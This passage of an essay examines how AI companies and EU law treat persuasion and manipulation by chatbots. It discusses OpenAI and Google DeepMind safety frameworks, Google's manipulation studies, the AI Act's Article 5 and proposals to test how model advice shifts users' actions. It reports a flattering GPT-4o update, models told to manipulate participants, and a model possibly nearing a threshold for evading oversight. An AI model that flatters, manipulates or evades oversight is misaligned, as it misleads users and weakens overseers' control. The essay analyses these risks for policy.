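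This reasoning suits organised campaigns, because a test of the model alone can't show how many people a propagandist will reach, while monitoring might reveal a thousand accounts posting the same message. It suits accidental influence less well. The flattering GPT-4o update involved no campaign, and it reached users for days before OpenAI withdrew it. The new framework's list of severe harms also includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a "single incident". A thousand separate conversations that each did some harm probably wouldn't qualify, however much harm they did in total.

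Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and if severe harm could reasonably result. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this threshold but calls it exploratory. That version was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

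Google recommends protecting a model capable of harmful manipulation against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the costlier security it recommends for models that could automate AI research. Its reasons are that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. Much the same reasons might justify OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, but Google uses them to decide how much protection is worth paying for. That seems a better use of them, because a slow harm can still be large.

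Google's tests have begun to cover behaviour too. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people, in which researchers told models to manipulate participants over simulated investments or dietary supplements. The models were least successful at this on health, and success in one field didn't predict success in another, so a single score for manipulativeness would be misleading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on manipulation, which includes testing by outsiders. According to the summary that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that this model was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and evading oversight, but manipulation was not on that list.

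Google classes manipulation as misuse, which requires someone to exploit the model to do harm. That definition covers a fraudster who uses a chatbot to empty people's savings accounts, but not a chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people without anyone intending harm, or the kind of gradual change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two forms of AI influence on people, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique is meant to seriously distort someone's behaviour, or does so, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they wouldn't otherwise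 have taken, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely. The other ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Under Article 5, a company can therefore be held responsible for a mediated effect, and the person's own decision is part of the offence. The article also includes a "but for" test, which is hard to apply to a single person. The false midnight deadline in Nora's case would count as deceptive if it was a technique rather than an error, and it may well have changed her decision. But moving to Bristol for a better-paid job isn't obviously a significant harm, so the ban might not apply. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm, and lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

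The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which it defines partly by a model's reach. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. This complements Article 5, which addresses what a system does to an individual. But the word "strategic" suggests a purpose, so widespread accidental errors may also fall outside the code's definition.

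### If influence counts as action

A company that counted influence as real-world action would give an effect produced through a person the same weight in its risk assessments as an equally large effect produced through a tool. Its tests would record what people do, because the petition experiments showed that opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. They would also include models that haven't been told to persuade, since those are the ones most people use. Before an update, the company could ask the old and new versions the same few hundred questions about health, money and relationships, and check whether the advice had shifted. This would cost little and need no human participants, but it wouldn't measure the effects of the advice.

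The company could measure the effects by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot and publishing any difference in what they went on to do. Companies already run live tests to find out what users like. But this test would raise privacy concerns, because the company would have to find out whether people saw a doctor or left a job. The same information would help it persuade them. Rosenberg wants regulators to ban platforms from "closing the loop" around users to persuade them, for instance by tracking their emotions through their voices and faces. A carelessly written ban could also stop a company from discovering that its chatbot was doing harm, or a tutor from noticing that a pupil was confused.

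Limits on influence should depend on how the influence works as well as how large it is. A cap on total influence would have removed the accurate argument, which was the best of the three replies to Nora, while rules against hidden sponsorship and invented deadlines would have allowed it. Monitoring and correcting honest advice that might be wrong makes more sense than banning it.

Treating all speech as force would ignore the difference between pushing people and persuading them. Someone who is pushed down the stairs has no choice about falling, whereas someone whom a chatbot advises to move to another city can check the sums, ring a relative and decide to stay. If a physical effect were enough to justify restricting a text, a chatbot that led Chinese parents to book vaccinations would face tighter limits than one that everyone ignored, and so would a pamphlet that persuaded people to vote.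 Governments would have a new excuse to close newspapers they dislike, and a man who attacked his neighbour after reading something online could claim that the text was responsible.
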